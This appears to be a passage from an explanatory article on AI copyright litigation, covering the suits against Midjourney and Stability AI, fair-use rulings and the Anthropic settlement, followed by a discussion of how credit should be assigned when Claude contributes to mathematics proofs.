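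In September 2026 Judge Orrick postponed the next main hearing to 29 September 2027 and warned that he didn't expect to allow further delays. At that hearing he will consider whether the artists can represent others as a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. There is no trial date. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) lists the remaining claims, which are for copyright infringement against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and under trademark law against Midjourney.

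The film studios' case against Midjourney depends much less on how the model works. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, Warner Bros. sued in September, and the court has since combined the suits. The studios complain that Midjourney produces images of Bart Simpson, Darth Vader and other characters they own. As with Snoopy, an output can infringe without matching any frame of a film. Midjourney's main defence is that training on the studios' images was fair use.

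On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over all the pictures and videos, with their captions, that it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Someone at the company must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The studios' experts will be able to search the training set of a leading commercial generator, which independent researchers can't do. They could count the pictures of Darth Vader in it and look for the sources of particular outputs, though the public may never learn everything they find.

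Midjourney also asked the court in July to reject the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability. The studios reply that the decision doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The court had not ruled on the request when it approved the handover.

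Moon (2026), in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*, reported that Midjourney also requested records of the studios' own use of AI. A judge had limited what the studios must disclose to AI work that reaches consumers. According to Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Midjourney argues that internal records, such as any on storyboarding with AI, might show that the studios also train on unlicensed material. The studios' lawyer called the request a fishing expedition. Even if Midjourney is right, the records would be evidence of industry custom and wouldn't make its pictures of Bart Simpson any less recognisable.

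### Permission

If a company trains an image generator on a billion pictures without asking the artists, it has copied those pictures even if the generator never produces anything close to any of them. The artists' objection that nobody asked or paid them therefore applies whether or not the outputs are new.

A clipart buyer has paid for permission, while AI companies generally argue that they don't need permission because training is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some unlicensed copying. To decide whether copying is fair use, judges weigh its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

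Within days of each other in June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about the last fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original works. Both ruled that a company's training was fair use on the facts before them. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared the writers' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Vince Chhabria, in the case that Richard Kadrey and others brought against Meta, rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless competing books. He thought a flood of new works could harm the market for the old ones even if it copied none of them, but the writers had not presented evidence of this harm.

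Chhabria's argument matters for the clipart debate because it doesn't assume that the outputs are copies of training examples or assembled from pieces of them. It is stronger if the outputs are new, since a near-copy competes mainly with its original, while new pictures in every style compete with all working illustrators. Defending generators on the grounds that their outputs are new therefore doesn't answer the argument.

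Contreras (2026), a University of Utah law professor who keeps a scorecard of these cases, reads the Meta ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because of the other side's poor lawyering. In a third case, the court ruled against the legal research firm Ross, which had done the training, and an appeals court heard arguments in June 2026. Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic settled that case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, a rare example of a price for works taken without permission.

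The question is unsettled. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 138 American lawsuits against AI companies on 29 August. Late in October, dozens of outsiders asked to advise the judge in the consolidated suits against OpenAI. Midjourney and Runway supported OpenAI on fair use, while a group of law professors and some AI startups supported the authors and publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026).

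A 2019 European directive lets companies copy works for data mining if they can lawfully access them and the owner hasn't reserved the right. Lawyers dispute how far this covers training generators. Under such a rule an artist has to opt out, whereas nobody may use a clipart publisher's drawings without buying a licence. Iris Luckhaus found early drafts in LAION's list that she hadn't known were online, so she could hardly have opted out of their use.

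### Who signs a theorem

Copyright doesn't settle who gets credit for a proof, so mathematicians have to decide who counts as an author without much help from it. It protects the wording of a proof but not the theorem or the method, which anyone may use. Under the reasoning in Thaler's case, Claude can't own the text of the Riemann proof, and any claim Levent Alpöge has would cover only what he contributed to it.

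Anthropic lists Claude as an author of mathematics papers, while OpenAI signs as a company, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). By then, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

American copyright law treats an employer as the author of what its staff write at work, which is a precedent for a company signing a paper. But a person still has to have written it, and readers can't tell from OpenAI's signature who did what. Listing Claude is more informative about where the steps came from, though Claude can't answer a referee's questions next year or take responsibility for an error, as authors are expected to do.

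The human-only rule can also mislead readers. Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end of the work. If such a proof carried only his name, readers would credit him with steps he says he didn't find. A rule that reserves authorship for people therefore needs a separate, accurate statement of what the machine contributed.
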